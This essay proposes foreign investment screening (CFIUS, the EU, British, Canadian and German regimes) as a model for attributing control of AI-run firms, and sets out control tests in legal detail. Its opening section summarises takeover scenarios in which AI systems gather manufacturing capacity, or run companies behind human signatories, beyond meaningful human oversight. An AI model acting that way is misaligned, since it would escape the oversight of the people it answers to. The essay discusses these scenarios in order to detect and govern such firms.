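# Foreign investment screening as a model for identifying who controls AI-run firms

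## What investment screening is and why it is compared with AI-run firms

Foreign investment screening is a government's review of the purchases and stakes that foreign investors take in domestic companies, to find out whether they endanger national security. The best known reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments that the Treasury chairs. Most rich countries now have a similar screening authority. A screening authority has to ask who really controls the buyer and who would control the company after the deal. The share register doesn't answer either question, because a fund with a Luxembourg address may take its instructions from a government ministry on another continent.

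A similar question comes up about AI-run firms, which are legally registered companies whose important decisions an AI system makes in practice. An AI system might decide what a manufacturer builds, whom it hires and how much it borrows, while people still hold all the shares. No public office currently has the job of officially finding that an AI system makes a company's important decisions. An official finding that a named party controls a company is called an attribution of control. Screening authorities are a natural place to look for a model because they already make such findings about people, companies and states.

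### Why it matters who is behind a factory

Much of the case for caring about this rests on how fast AI could expand physical production. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the think tank Forethought, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The loop could begin without new robots. AI systems would direct human workers in real time through phones or other sensors, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the manual work. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots might at first double in about a year. They call the note rough and hold its numbers loosely.

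Two of their claims are relevant to how much warning people would get. The first is that many of the ways AI systems could overthrow human rule depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control. The second is that physical growth would start later and go more slowly than growth in the AI systems' own abilities, because a developer can run millions of copies of a model as soon as training ends, while millions of robots take years to make. A new factory or power plant is much easier to see than activity on a company's own servers, and according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a runaway improvement of AI inside a developer might give outsiders no visible warning.

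So construction could serve as a warning, but only to someone who can tell on whose behalf it is happening. A neighbouring government looking at a satellite photograph of forty new robot plants couldn't tell whether a company is expanding, a state is arming under commercial cover, or an AI system is gathering capacity that no person asked for. Each case calls for a very different response. A government that mistook an AI system's build-up for ordinary business would miss the warning, while one that made the opposite mistake could start a dispute with another state over a car factory.

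Published scenarios of AI takeover tend not to explain how governments would identify AI-run firms. In one scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies automate one department at a time, without planning to automate everything, until almost the whole business runs without meaningful human oversight. Several governments notice that automated companies control most manufacturing and pass laws requiring human oversight of major business decisions, and other countries then offer the companies tax incentives to move. To enforce such a law, an official would have to show that no human makes a particular company's major decisions, even though the company has a board and a registered office. This would be even harder in a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where companies keep human employees because the law bars AI systems from some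 settings. The employees spend most of their time receiving and carrying out the AI's instructions, so an inspector could find many human signatures without learning who made the decisions.

People disagree about whether many AI-run firms will exist. Byrnes, in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, thinks that keeping AI under human control would be an unprecedented global challenge, if it is possible at all, but reports that many others expect AI systems to remain tools, either inevitably or through ordinary regulation. BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* describes an insurer with no employees and leaves open whether such firms are five or fifteen years away. An authority would need a way to recognise AI-run firms even if they were rare.

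### Owning, managing and controlling

Three things that ordinary speech runs together need separating. To own a company is to hold its shares, which usually bring a claim on the profits and a vote. To manage it is to run the business from day to day: hiring, buying, setting prices. To control it is to have the power to determine, direct or decide its important matters, and under the US statute, whose text appears in Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, that power counts even if its holder never uses it. (The full legal test has many more parts.)

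One person may own, manage and control a village bakery. In a larger company, these roles may be split. A parent company with most of the shares may leave the managers alone for years and still control the business, because it could replace them at any time. An AI system might likewise manage a firm's purchasing, or nearly everything, while people keep control because the directors read its proposals and sometimes refuse them. The firm becomes AI-run when the directors approve every proposal and no longer decide anything that matters. It is hard to say exactly when that happens, and the American definition makes it harder because it counts unused power as control, so shareholders who could switch the system off but never do would still have control.

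*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives a plausible account of how a company could come to be run by AI. Fagan argues that owners delegate decisions to managers because managers can respond to events that no instruction foresaw. As decisions become computable, that advantage shrinks, and owners can delegate those decisions to machines, possibly including the supervision of other machines. Fagan's example is a newsletter that gathers articles, mails them out and collects payment by itself. At the time of writing, Fagan saw no corporation that had eliminated managerial discretion, because some changes can't be foreseen. Fagan worries mainly about ownership that nobody can trace. If the newsletter's records went missing, it would carry on without a known owner. An AI-run firm poses a different problem, because its register may be complete and correct and still not show who controls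 the firm, which is what an authority needs to know.

Company law doesn't supply that fact either. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system yet has legal personhood, and the law ties every AI action to a legal person and, through it, to identifiable humans. It does so because a court can't jail software. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires directors to be natural persons. An AI-run firm therefore looks like any other on paper. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned in 2018 that algorithms could operate through legal entities beyond the effective reach of regulation.

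*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Each of its acts would carry a secure digital certificate, so that anyone could trace the act to the company and then to its human owners. An injured customer would therefore know whom to sue. Companies that adopted this form would also be declaring that AI manages them. The method of investment screening would matter for other companies, whose official documents name human directors while an AI system makes the decisions.

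Some people would say that shareholders ultimately control a firm, whatever its software does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) includes a counter-argument from a writer named Millidge, that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology grows fast. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But the landowners kept control of their land, and fell behind because other people's assets grew faster. The example is evidence that owners as a class can lose influence, but it doesn't show that shareholders lose control of their own company.

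### How the American committee works

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in May 1975, when oil-exporting countries were investing their new money in American stocks and bonds. A Treasury memorandum cited by the Congressional Research Service (2018) said the committee was meant to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions" on foreign investment. The National Archives' *Executive Order 11858* (1975) lists its main duty as monitoring the impact of that investment, and it had no power to stop a deal. Japanese purchases of defence-related firms later worried Congress, and in 1988 the Exon-Florio amendment to the Defense Production Act let the President suspend or prohibit transactions (CFIUS, *Laws and Guidance*). Congress revised the law in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy commercial operations at six American ports, and gave the committee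 its first basis in statute. In 2018, when the chief worry was China, Congress extended the committee's reach to some stakes that bring no control, in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to some land near military sites. Each expansion followed alarm about particular buyers, and powers over whoever controls AI-run firms may well not come until there is similar alarm about them.

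The committee has nine voting members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025): the Secretaries of the Treasury (who chairs it), State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence are non-voting members. The Department of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farming, and five White House offices observe.

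If a Dutch holding company agrees to buy a maker of robot arms in Ohio, the two companies can usually choose whether to notify CFIUS. Filing is compulsory only in certain cases, such as when the target makes critical technology that is subject to export licensing. Companies have a reason to file voluntarily because a deal that CFIUS clears gets a "safe harbour", meaning that the government won't reopen it except in cases such as a material misstatement by the companies. If they don't file, the deal stays open to review and a forced sale indefinitely.

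The companies can file a short form called a declaration, and CFIUS has 30 days to respond. It may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, reply that it can't reach a conclusion from the declaration, or open a review itself. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. The Treasury and one other agency lead the review, and the Director of National Intelligence supplies an analysis of the threat. If doubts remain, CFIUS investigates for up to 45 more days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. Meanwhile, it may negotiate a mitigation agreement, which sets binding conditions for the deal to go ahead. If no conditions would be enough and the companies won't withdraw, the case goes to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision.

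A full case takes 105 days from full notice to presidential decision, or 120 with the extension. It can also take longer. In 2025, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress*, lapses in government funding stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total. If robots double in a year, their number grows by about 22 per cent during a 105-day case, which looks manageable. But Davidson and Hadshar think that doublings could eventually take days or weeks. If each doubling took two weeks, the number of robots would grow about 180-fold during the same case. A finding about who controls a firm would have to come early in such a build-up to be useful.

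CFIUS is also limited as a source of warning because the law requires it to keep what companies tell it confidential, including the fact that they filed. Outsiders therefore seldom learn what it concluded about control unless the President acts or the companies talk. Politics can affect presidential findings too. President Biden prohibited Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, but President Trump ordered a new review in April 2025 and announced the next month that the deal could proceed as a "partnership" instead of an acquisition based on control.

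### The other regimes

In the European Union, the member states do the screening. Regulation (EU) 2026/1386, which applies from 17 January 2028 and replaces a looser 2019 regulation, gives them a common framework. The regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union*, 2026) requires every state to have a screening mechanism, with a first review of no more than 45 days and a deeper investigation where necessary. All 27 states already have a mechanism, and Cyprus was the last to introduce one, in April 2026, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026). National authorities keep the final say over approvals, remedies and prohibitions, as Pandiello (2026) points out in *EU tightens foreign investment net, but capitals keep final say*. They must also share information on the riskier cases with each other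 and the European Commission. This makes the EU system a better precedent for warning than the secrecy of American screening, because an official suspicion in one country can reach the others.

According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the framework does not require states to screen greenfield investment, though some do. Greenfield investment means building a new business or facility instead of buying an existing one.

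Britain screens investments under its National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022. Canada uses the Investment Canada Act of 1985, to which Parliament added national security reviews in 2009. Australia relies on its Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, and Japan on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Lawmakers have repeatedly amended all three older laws. Unusually, the British act covers British buyers as well as foreign ones, which suggests that a screening system can work without using the buyer's nationality to trigger a review.

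Even so, legislators wrote these laws with foreign states and foreign investors in mind. Applying them to an AI system that controls a company is a proposal by analogy, which neither the American nor the European rules provide for. The American rules define a "foreign person" as a foreign national, government or entity, or an entity that one of these controls or could control. The EU regulation defines a "foreign investor" as a person without a member state's nationality, or an undertaking or entity organised under the law of a country outside the Union. An AI system fits neither definition. Artificial intelligence does appear in the EU regulation, but as something to protect from buyers. It is on the list of sensitive technologies for which investors need permission before they buy in, as the European Parliament's *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026) sets out.

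The American rules also apply only to transactions. If the American shareholders of an American company let an AI system take over its purchasing, then its pricing and finally its investment plans, CFIUS would have no deal or foreign buyer to review.

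## How the law decides who controls a company

CFIUS can review a purchase in any industry if it could give a foreign person control of an American business. The 2007 statute left the committee to define control, and the definition is in a single section of the federal regulations, 31 CFR 800.208. The US Treasury's *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (2008) kept the approach of the 1991 rules, which described what a controller can do and set no percentage of shares.

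### What counts as power

*§ 800.208 Control*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), currently defines control as the "power, direct or indirect, whether or not exercised" to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a company.

Power here means the ability to decide a matter. An investor with a board seat and ordinary votes may sway a company's decisions, but the US Treasury explained in 2008 that this is only influence unless the investor can decide the matter or cause the decision. When several commenters asked where influence ends and control begins, the department gave them more worked examples but no general formula.

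A power is indirect when its holder acts through someone else. For example, an investor may wholly own a subsidiary that votes the target's shares. The investor still controls the target, just as it would if it acted through an agent. Tracing a long chain of such owners is a large task.

The phrase "whether or not exercised" matters most in practice. Suppose a foreign company buys every share of an American one and keeps all the existing directors, who are American. The business runs as before, but the buyer has control because it could replace the board tomorrow. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons*, which took effect in 2020, gives this example and a harder one. In the harder one, a foreign buyer takes 50 per cent of the votes in a company whose important decisions need more than half, and promises by contract not to use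 its votes for ten years. CFIUS can still review the deal as one that could bring control, because the buyer has only postponed the use of its power. But an investor with 20 per cent who signs an irrevocable agreement that completely rules out control doesn't control the company, because it can't get the power back by waiting or by changing its mind.

The buyer in the ten-year example has exactly half the votes, so once the promise ran out it could block decisions but couldn't pass them alone. Under the American test, the power to block important decisions, called negative control, counts as control. A company can therefore have more than one controller. If a foreign company and an American company each own half of a joint venture, and each can veto its important decisions, both control it.

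### The routes to control

The regulation lists the ways in which someone may hold this power:

- a majority of the votes, or a "dominant minority", such as a large block in a company whose other shares are scattered
- seats on the board
- proxy voting, which means casting votes on behalf of other shareholders
- a special share (often known as a golden share), which carries rights out of proportion to its value
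- contracts
- formal or informal arrangements to act in concert
- "other means"

The regulation's first two examples deal with informal arrangements, which are hard to prove. In both, an American investor holds 50 per cent of a company and five unrelated foreign investors hold 10 per cent each. If the five financed their purchase jointly and vote as a block, they have an informal arrangement and together they control the company. If they have no such arrangement, none of them controls it. Because the shareholdings are the same in both cases, an official has to look at who paid for the shares and how the holders voted. CFIUS also considers whether the investors are related and whether they are agencies of the same foreign state. According to the US Treasury, a trustee who can vote several parties' shares at its own discretion also counts as voting them in concert, even if the parties are unrelated.

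The words "or other means" leave the list open, which would let CFIUS consider a means of control that officials didn't foresee when they wrote the rule, such as a company's dependence on software that makes its decisions. But CFIUS can review only a "transaction", and a contract by itself usually isn't one, even though contracts can give control under the definition. The term covers mergers, purchases of shares or proxies, joint ventures, and leases or concessions that let the operator make substantially all the business decisions as if it were the owner.

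That last condition is demanding. In one example, a foreign company signs an agreement to run an American toll road for 99 years, but the American company still performs the safety and security work, monitors the operator and can end the agreement for a breach. The agreement does not count as a transaction, despite its length.

The target also has to be a business. According to the US Treasury, a foreign buyer of an empty warehouse doesn't acquire a business, but a buyer that also takes the warehouse's staff, customer list, equipment and inventory software does. The control test doesn't cover buying a company's proprietary software alone, but it does cover buying the software along with the customer lists, branding, trademarks and domain names.

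### The ten important matters

Control is power over "important matters", and the regulation lists ten:

1. selling, leasing, mortgaging or otherwise transferring the company's principal assets, even in the ordinary course of business
2. reorganising, merging or dissolving the company
3. closing, moving or substantially altering its production, operating or research facilities
4. major spending and investment, issuing shares or debt, paying dividends, and approving the operating budget
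5. choosing new lines of business
6. entering, ending or failing to perform significant contracts
7. the company's policies for handling confidential technical, financial or other proprietary information
8. appointing or dismissing officers and senior managers or, in a partnership, the general partner
9. appointing or dismissing employees who have access to sensitive technology or classified government information
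10. amending the company's charter or similar documents on any of the other nine

Shareholders normally vote on a merger or a change to the charter, and the board normally approves the budget. But managers well below the board often sign significant contracts, write the rules for confidential files and hire engineers. The definition therefore covers power over fairly ordinary business as well as major decisions. The list is also open-ended, since it includes power over "any other similarly important matters".

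The regulation doesn't say how many of these matters a controller must be able to decide. In 2008 several commenters argued that power over a single one shouldn't be enough, and wanted the rule at least to say that CFIUS would weigh all the circumstances. The US Treasury left the list unchanged and replied that the committee already works case by case, looking at the size of the stake, the rights that come with it, any other rights, and the restrictions on using them. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign private equity fund has control of an American company after buying 7 per cent of it and getting the right to terminate its significant contracts. The example mentions no other right, which suggests that power over one matter can be enough.

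### Vetoes that don't count

If every veto were control, almost any careful minority investor would be a controller. Someone who owns a tenth of a company can lose everything if the majority sells its assets to a friend at a low price, so minority investors commonly ask for the right to block such things. The regulation names six protections that don't amount to control in themselves. An investor may have the power to:

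- prevent the sale or pledge of all or substantially all the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy
- prevent contracts between the company and its majority investors or their affiliates
- prevent the company from guaranteeing those investors' debts
- buy more shares to avoid dilution when the company issues new ones
- prevent changes to the existing rights of its own class of shares
- prevent charter amendments on any of these points

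The US Treasury explained in 2008 that these rights are on the list because they protect the value of the minority's investment and don't affect business strategy or day-to-day management.

Commenters proposed many additions. The department accepted two, the veto over bankruptcy and the veto over changes to a class of shares. It said CFIUS would "consider favorably" several others but made no promises about them. One of these, the power to prevent fundamental changes in a company's business or operational strategy, seems close to power over strategy. The department remained free to find that these rights, alone or together, gave control in a particular deal. So an investor who asks for a veto outside the six can't be sure whether it would count as control until CFIUS has reviewed the deal.

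### The worked examples

The regulation has eight examples of its own, and the numbers in them are the best guide to how the test works.

| Stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | Right to terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 per cent | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 per cent | One of seven board seats, and the listed minority protections | No |
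| 20 per cent | Two listed protections, with an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |
| Five holders with 10 per cent each | An informal arrangement to act together | Yes, as a group |
| Five holders with 10 per cent each | No arrangement | No |
| General partner with 2 per cent | Sole authority over the partnership and its fund | Yes, alone |
| Two limited partners with 49 per cent each | Vetoes over major investments, and the choice of the fund's representatives on company boards | Yes, together with the general partner |

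The investor with 9 per cent has control because it can keep a chief executive in office even if the holders of the other 91 per cent want that person gone. A manager who knows this has good reason to listen to that investor. The investor with 13 per cent doesn't have control, because it has only one director, whom the other six can outvote on everything.

The regulation's partnership examples show most clearly that control doesn't depend on how much money an investor supplies. A private equity fund is often a limited partnership, in which limited partners supply nearly all the money and a general partner makes the decisions. In the first example, two limited partners together hold 98 per cent and have no control, while the general partner holds 2 per cent and controls both the partnership and its fund. If the limited partners can also veto major investments and choose who represents the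 fund on the boards of the companies it owns, all three partners have control, even though their stakes are the same as before.

Another section of the rules in the eCFR lists further rights that would give a limited partner control of a fund, including the right to unilaterally dismiss, select or set the pay of the general partner. Setting pay is not one of the ten important matters. But when commenters asked the US Treasury to add these rights to the general definition, it answered that the definition already covered each of them in substance.

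### Why there is no threshold

The US Treasury wrote that its definition of control "eschews bright lines". Shares and board seats are relevant, but neither necessarily decides the question. One commenter asked whether CFIUS would always find control above some level of ownership, and the department said there was no such level.

In the worked examples, a 25 per cent threshold would miss the investors with 7 and 9 per cent and the general partner with 2 per cent, all of whom have control. It would include the two limited partners with 49 per cent each, who have no control in the first version of the example. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would still miss the three small holders, and would add the investors with 13 and 20 per cent, who don't have control either. No single threshold sorts these cases correctly, because the investors' power came from negotiated rights and not from the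 size of their stakes. If the threshold were published, a buyer could also avoid review by keeping its stake just below it.

The American rules do contain one number. A foreign investor with 10 per cent or less of the votes doesn't have control if it holds them "solely for the purpose of passive investment". The stake must be both small and passive. A foreign company that buys 7 per cent on the open market as a passive investment falls outside the control test, but the private equity fund with 7 per cent and the right to end contracts falls within it. An investor with 5 per cent and one of eleven board seats isn't passive, though it may not have control either. The US Treasury said that the rules had never exempted an investment merely for being small.

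The passivity condition has a weakness because part of it depends on the investor's intentions. The investor must not plan or intend to exercise control, or later develop any purpose other than passive investment. Officials can check a shareholder agreement for vetoes, but they usually find evidence of an intention only when the investor acts on it.

### Stakes that bring less than control

A functional test of control still leaves out an investor who has no power to decide anything but learns a great deal. Suppose a foreign fund buys 4 per cent of an American company that makes a sensitive technology, and its representative may attend board meetings without voting. Through those meetings, the fund learns which designs work, which customers are buying and when the company will run out of money.

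The 2018 extension of CFIUS's powers covers such purchases only in TID (technology, infrastructure and data) businesses. These companies make or develop critical technologies, perform certain functions for critical infrastructure such as pipelines and ports, or hold sensitive personal data on US citizens. The main numerical test for data is whether a company has collected certain kinds of information, such as health or location records, on more than a million people in the past year.

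Under FindLaw's text of *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a non-controlling stake in a TID business is a "covered investment" if it gives the foreign investor any one of three things: access to important nonpublic technical information; a board seat, or the right to nominate a board member or observe board meetings; or involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

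The US Treasury defines "involvement" broadly. A right to give input into a final decision, or to consult with or advise the person who makes it, is enough, even if the investor never uses that right. The decision must be substantive, such as one about pricing, supply arrangements, research budgets, factory locations, or physical and cyber security. Purely administrative decisions don't count. In one example, a foreign company owns 4 per cent of a port operator. Its stake is a covered investment if it comes with the right to approve which customers may use a container terminal, but not if it comes instead with a right to claim certain tax credits. The rule also doesn't cover a fund that learns only that a company has finished a prototype, with no technical details.

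The rules set no minimum size for investments or companies. Commenters asked for one, but the department refused because it wanted to consider size along with the other facts of each case. Some countries' investors are exempt from this part of the rules, but not from the control test. The committee at first chose Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, citing their close intelligence-sharing and defence-industrial ties with the United States.

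The extension covers only an "investment", which means acquiring an equity interest, including an option or similar instrument that converts into one. A consultant who advises a chip maker on every important decision but owns no shares isn't making a covered investment, though one with a 1 per cent stake might be.

### The European test

The new EU regulation uses a broader idea than the American concept of control. The European Parliament and Council define a foreign investment as one that aims at lasting and direct links between the investor and a company in the Union, and that makes possible "effective participation in the management or control" of the company. According to the regulation's introductory recitals, such participation is certain where the investor has decisive influence, meaning that it can determine the company's commercial policy, alone or jointly, in law or in fact. Participation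 may also exist where the investor can only "materially impact" the company's policy, behaviour or decisions.

The American rules cover influence short of control only in TID businesses and only for particular rights, while the European rules can cover it in any kind of company. The European recitals mention contracts as a possible source of influence, "including leverage resulting from supplier relationships". A company that buys a crucial part from one supplier may have to consider that supplier's wishes, whoever owns the shares. But the definition requires the foreign investor to make capital available, so a supplier with leverage and no money in the company isn't an investor.

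The regulation excludes portfolio investments, which are purchases of securities without the intention of influencing management or control. In *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, the law firm A&O Shearman says asset managers should welcome this but doubts that it will change much in practice. Some national laws already contain similar definitions, and the authorities tend to look at whether the investor has crossed a voting threshold or acquired control rather than at its stated purpose. Member states may still set their own thresholds, and the firm expects the wide differences between them to persist.

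### Britain's steps and its rule for assets

Britain combines fixed thresholds with an open test. Under section 8 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a person gains control of a company when their shareholding rises above 25 per cent, rises above 50 per cent, or reaches 75 per cent. An investor who goes from 30 to 45 per cent therefore crosses no threshold. The same thresholds apply to voting rights. They follow British company law, in which a special resolution needs 75 per cent of the votes cast and an ordinary resolution needs a simple majority. A holder with more than a quarter of the votes can block a special resolution, and a holder with more than half can pass an ordinary one.

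Two more cases cover power that the percentage steps would miss. The first is when someone's voting rights let them pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs. The second is "material influence", where an acquisition enables a person to materially influence the company's policy. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2021) told clients that the government may find material influence at a low shareholding. A person who already has material influence doesn't gain control again by acquiring more of it, though crossing one of the percentage steps would still count.

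The British act also has a separate rule for assets, which can apply even when nobody buys a company or a share in one. The American control test has no real counterpart to this rule. As Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) summarises it, a person gains control of an asset by becoming able to use it, or to direct or control its use, or to do so to a greater extent than before. The asset can be land, equipment, or an idea or technique with economic value.

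In July 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, used this power to block the University of Manchester's agreement to license a vision-sensing technology, in versions called SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to the Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) describes a licence to develop, test, manufacture, use and sell products based on the technology. The Chinese company said it specialised in 3D rendering for uses such as still images, animation and virtual reality. Silicon UK's *UK Blocks China Licensing Sensor Tech From Manchester University* reported that the licence was a trigger event under section 9 of the act, which covers assets, and that the government considered the technology to have both civilian and military uses. According to Bray of the *South China Morning Post*, it was the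 first time the government had used the new powers against a licensing deal. The department varied the order in January 2023 (*Publication of notice of final order variation*, 2023).

The American rules have a nearly parallel example with the opposite result. An American maker of armoured personnel carriers has developed important technology for building them, and a foreign company wants a licence to manufacture with it. That licence is not a covered control transaction. The United States has other laws against exporting weapons technology, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But only the British rule treats using a company's assets as a form of control that a screening authority can stop, even when the user owns no part of the company.

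### Canada and Germany

Canada determines control mainly by how many voting shares an investor acquires, but also considers control in fact. Under the Investment Canada Act, an investor who acquires a majority of a corporation's voting shares acquires control. An investor who acquires a third or more, but less than a majority, is presumed to acquire control unless it shows that its shares don't give it control in fact. An investor who acquires less than a third generally doesn't acquire control. Parliament added an exception in 2013 that lets the responsible minister determine that a state-owned enterprise has acquired control in fact, regardless of its shareholding. These rules mainly determine which purchases need a general economic review. The national security review doesn't require a finding of control, because it also covers purchases of part of a business.

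Unlike the American definition, the Canadian presumption settles who has to prove what. An investor with 40 per cent must produce evidence that it lacks control, and if the evidence is unclear, the presumption stands. This helps an official who can't easily tell from well-drafted company documents who really controls the company.

Germany relies more heavily on voting thresholds. Its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance sets them at 10 per cent for defence companies and critical infrastructure, 20 per cent for a list of advanced technologies, and 25 per cent for most other companies. A fixed threshold can miss investments that a government wants to block. In 2018, China's State Grid tried to buy 20 per cent of 50Hertz, which runs part of the German electricity grid. The general threshold was then 25 per cent, so the government couldn't use its screening law and had its development bank, KfW,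 take the stake instead. Later that year, the government lowered the threshold for critical infrastructure to 10 per cent.

In 2021 Germany also added a functional element, which lets the authorities review some purchases below the thresholds if the investor gets effective participation in control by other means, such as extra board seats or vetoes over strategic decisions. This brings German law closer to American law, although the government must still establish that the investor's rights are comparable to those that a stake at the threshold would bring.

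### Control by contract in American tax law

A newer American definition of control does not depend on ownership. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025, denies several clean-energy tax credits to companies with close ties to certain foreign entities, chiefly Chinese ones. Part of the test is whether a company makes payments under a contract that gives such an entity "effective control" over production. This is narrower than control in fact over a whole company. It covers a supplier's or licensor's contractual right to decide how much a factory makes and when, decide who may buy the output, restrict access to data critical to production, or be the only party that may operate or repair necessary equipment. A licensor may also have effective control if it withholds the know-how the factory would need to operate independently. A manufacturer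 could have entirely American shareholders and directors and still fail this test because of its maintenance contract.

### What open tests gain and lose

An open test covers any form of control, so an investor can't avoid it by keeping their shareholding just under a set threshold. But people planning a deal can't always tell beforehand whether the test applies to them.

Investors have complained about this each time the US Treasury has revised the rules. In 2008 several commenters called the definition too expansive, or feared that it would expand because it lacked an objective standard. One predicted that foreign investors would give up the ordinary voting rights attached to their shares to avoid a finding of control, and that companies would be worse governed as a result. Another thought that the "great majority" of mergers and acquisitions would become subject to review. The Treasury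 replied that CFIUS had reviewed less than 10 per cent of foreign acquisitions from 2005 to 2007 and that it didn't expect the new wording to change the number much. This is a fair answer to the last complaint, since the broad definition had evidently not led to reviews of everything it covered, but not to the first two, because the figure leaves out deals that investors reshaped or abandoned for fear of a review.

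In 2019, when the US Treasury proposed rules to carry out the 2018 law, commenters argued that the bar for control was too low and discouraged investment. The Treasury replied in the final rule, which took effect in 2020, that Congress had not told it to narrow the definition, and that changing a well-established standard while so much else in the rules was changing would not make deals more certain. The second argument has some merit, because after three decades specialist lawyers know roughly which rights cause trouble, and a new definition would make some of that knowledge obsolete. But it is a better argument for keeping a familiar open test than for creating one in a field where nobody has experience yet.

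The complaint is strongest about secrecy. An open standard usually becomes more predictable as courts apply it and publish their reasons. In 2008 a commenter suggested that CFIUS regularly release redacted descriptions of the deals it had seen and say whether it considered each one a covered transaction. The US Treasury refused, citing national security and confidentiality. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the regulation's hypothetical examples, which, under the 2020 rule, are for information only and don't alter the meaning of the text.

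Governments have partly got round the problem by using numbers for the duty to report and open tests for the power to review. In Britain, a buyer who crosses a percentage threshold in one of 17 sensitive sectors may have to notify the government, while material influence only allows the government to call the deal in. The American rules are similar for buyers backed by foreign governments. One trigger for a compulsory filing is a "substantial interest", which the US Treasury defines as 25 per cent of the votes in the American business and 49 per cent for the foreign government's interest in the buyer. Below those figures, CFIUS can still review the deal if it finds out about it. Treasury has left the definition alone but, according to the Congressional Research Service, proposed a Known Investor Program in 2026 that may streamline filings for certain foreign investors who file often.

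## Following the chain of control to its end

The buyer named in a purchase agreement is often a shell company formed a few weeks earlier for that deal. The US Treasury Department tells companies that CFIUS doesn't regard shell companies as the "actual parties in interest", and suggests that a notice identify whether the real party is the buyer or one of its parents. To find that party, officials use the control test to identify who controls the buyer, then who controls that owner, and so on until they reach someone nobody else controls.

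### How a company becomes a foreign person

Under American law, CFIUS can review a purchase only if a foreign person is involved, so tracing control helps decide whether it has a case. Under the definition in FindLaw's copy of the regulations, any entity that a foreign person controls or could control is also a foreign person, so the status passes down through any number of subsidiaries. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign parent headquartered abroad controls a corporation that operates in the United States. Both companies are foreign persons, even though Americans hold half the parent's shares. The subsidiary is also a US business, so CFIUS could review it as the buyer in one deal and as the target in another.

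CustomsMobile's *Foreign entity* defines a company as a foreign entity if foreign law governs its formation and it also has either a principal place of business abroad or shares that trade mainly on foreign exchanges. A company is exempt if it can demonstrate that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity, but it may still be a foreign person, because control is a separate test. For example, a company based abroad is neither a foreign entity nor a foreign person if many unrelated foreign investors share 45 per cent of it and Americans hold the rest. If one of those foreign investors controls it, it becomes a foreign person, even though Americans still own 55 per cent. In another example, a foreign law giving the local government the right to appoint a company's board is enough to make the company a foreign person.

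The principal place of business matters most for investment funds, which often register in places where nobody makes their decisions. FindLaw's *Principal place of business* defines it as the primary location where management directs, controls or coordinates the entity's activities. For a fund, this is where the general partner, or someone acting for it, does so. A Cayman Islands fund with an American investment adviser could therefore count as a US entity, as the law firm Willkie explains in *Expanded CFIUS Jurisdiction Under FIRRMA Regulations*. The National Venture Capital Association, whose members run many such funds, welcomed the definition in its comments to the Treasury (NVCA, 2020).

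A fund manager might be tempted to tell CFIUS that its headquarters is in New York and tell a tax office that it is in the Caymans. So if the company's most recent filing with another government body put its headquarters outside the United States, CFIUS treats that location as its principal place of business, unless the company can show that it has since moved. This is a clever use of evidence, because the company usually made the earlier statement when it had no reason to look American.

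A fund whose manager is headquartered in New York is still a foreign person if the manager has a foreign parent that could replace the manager's directors, because the parent then controls the fund.

The fund's other investors, the limited partners, matter less to CFIUS's legal power. Under eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner may sit on the advisory board of a fund that invests in a sensitive business without making a covered investment if a general partner who isn't a foreign person manages the fund exclusively, the board can't control the fund's investment decisions, and some further conditions are met. In 2020, the US Treasury Department decided that one of the compulsory filing rules would count a foreign government's interest in the general partner but not its interest as a limited partner, because the general partner typically makes the day-to-day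 decisions. Even so, CFIUS often asks who the foreign limited partners are, where they are organised and who ultimately owns them, even if the fund has promised them confidentiality.

### The European beneficial owner

The EU regulation of 2026 has a name for the party at the end of the chain, which the 2019 regulation lacked. Under Article 2(6), as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, the beneficial owner is one or more natural persons who fit any of three descriptions:

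- they directly or indirectly own or control the foreign investor or the target company
- they ultimately benefit from the investment
- somebody makes the investment, or exercises control over it, on their behalf

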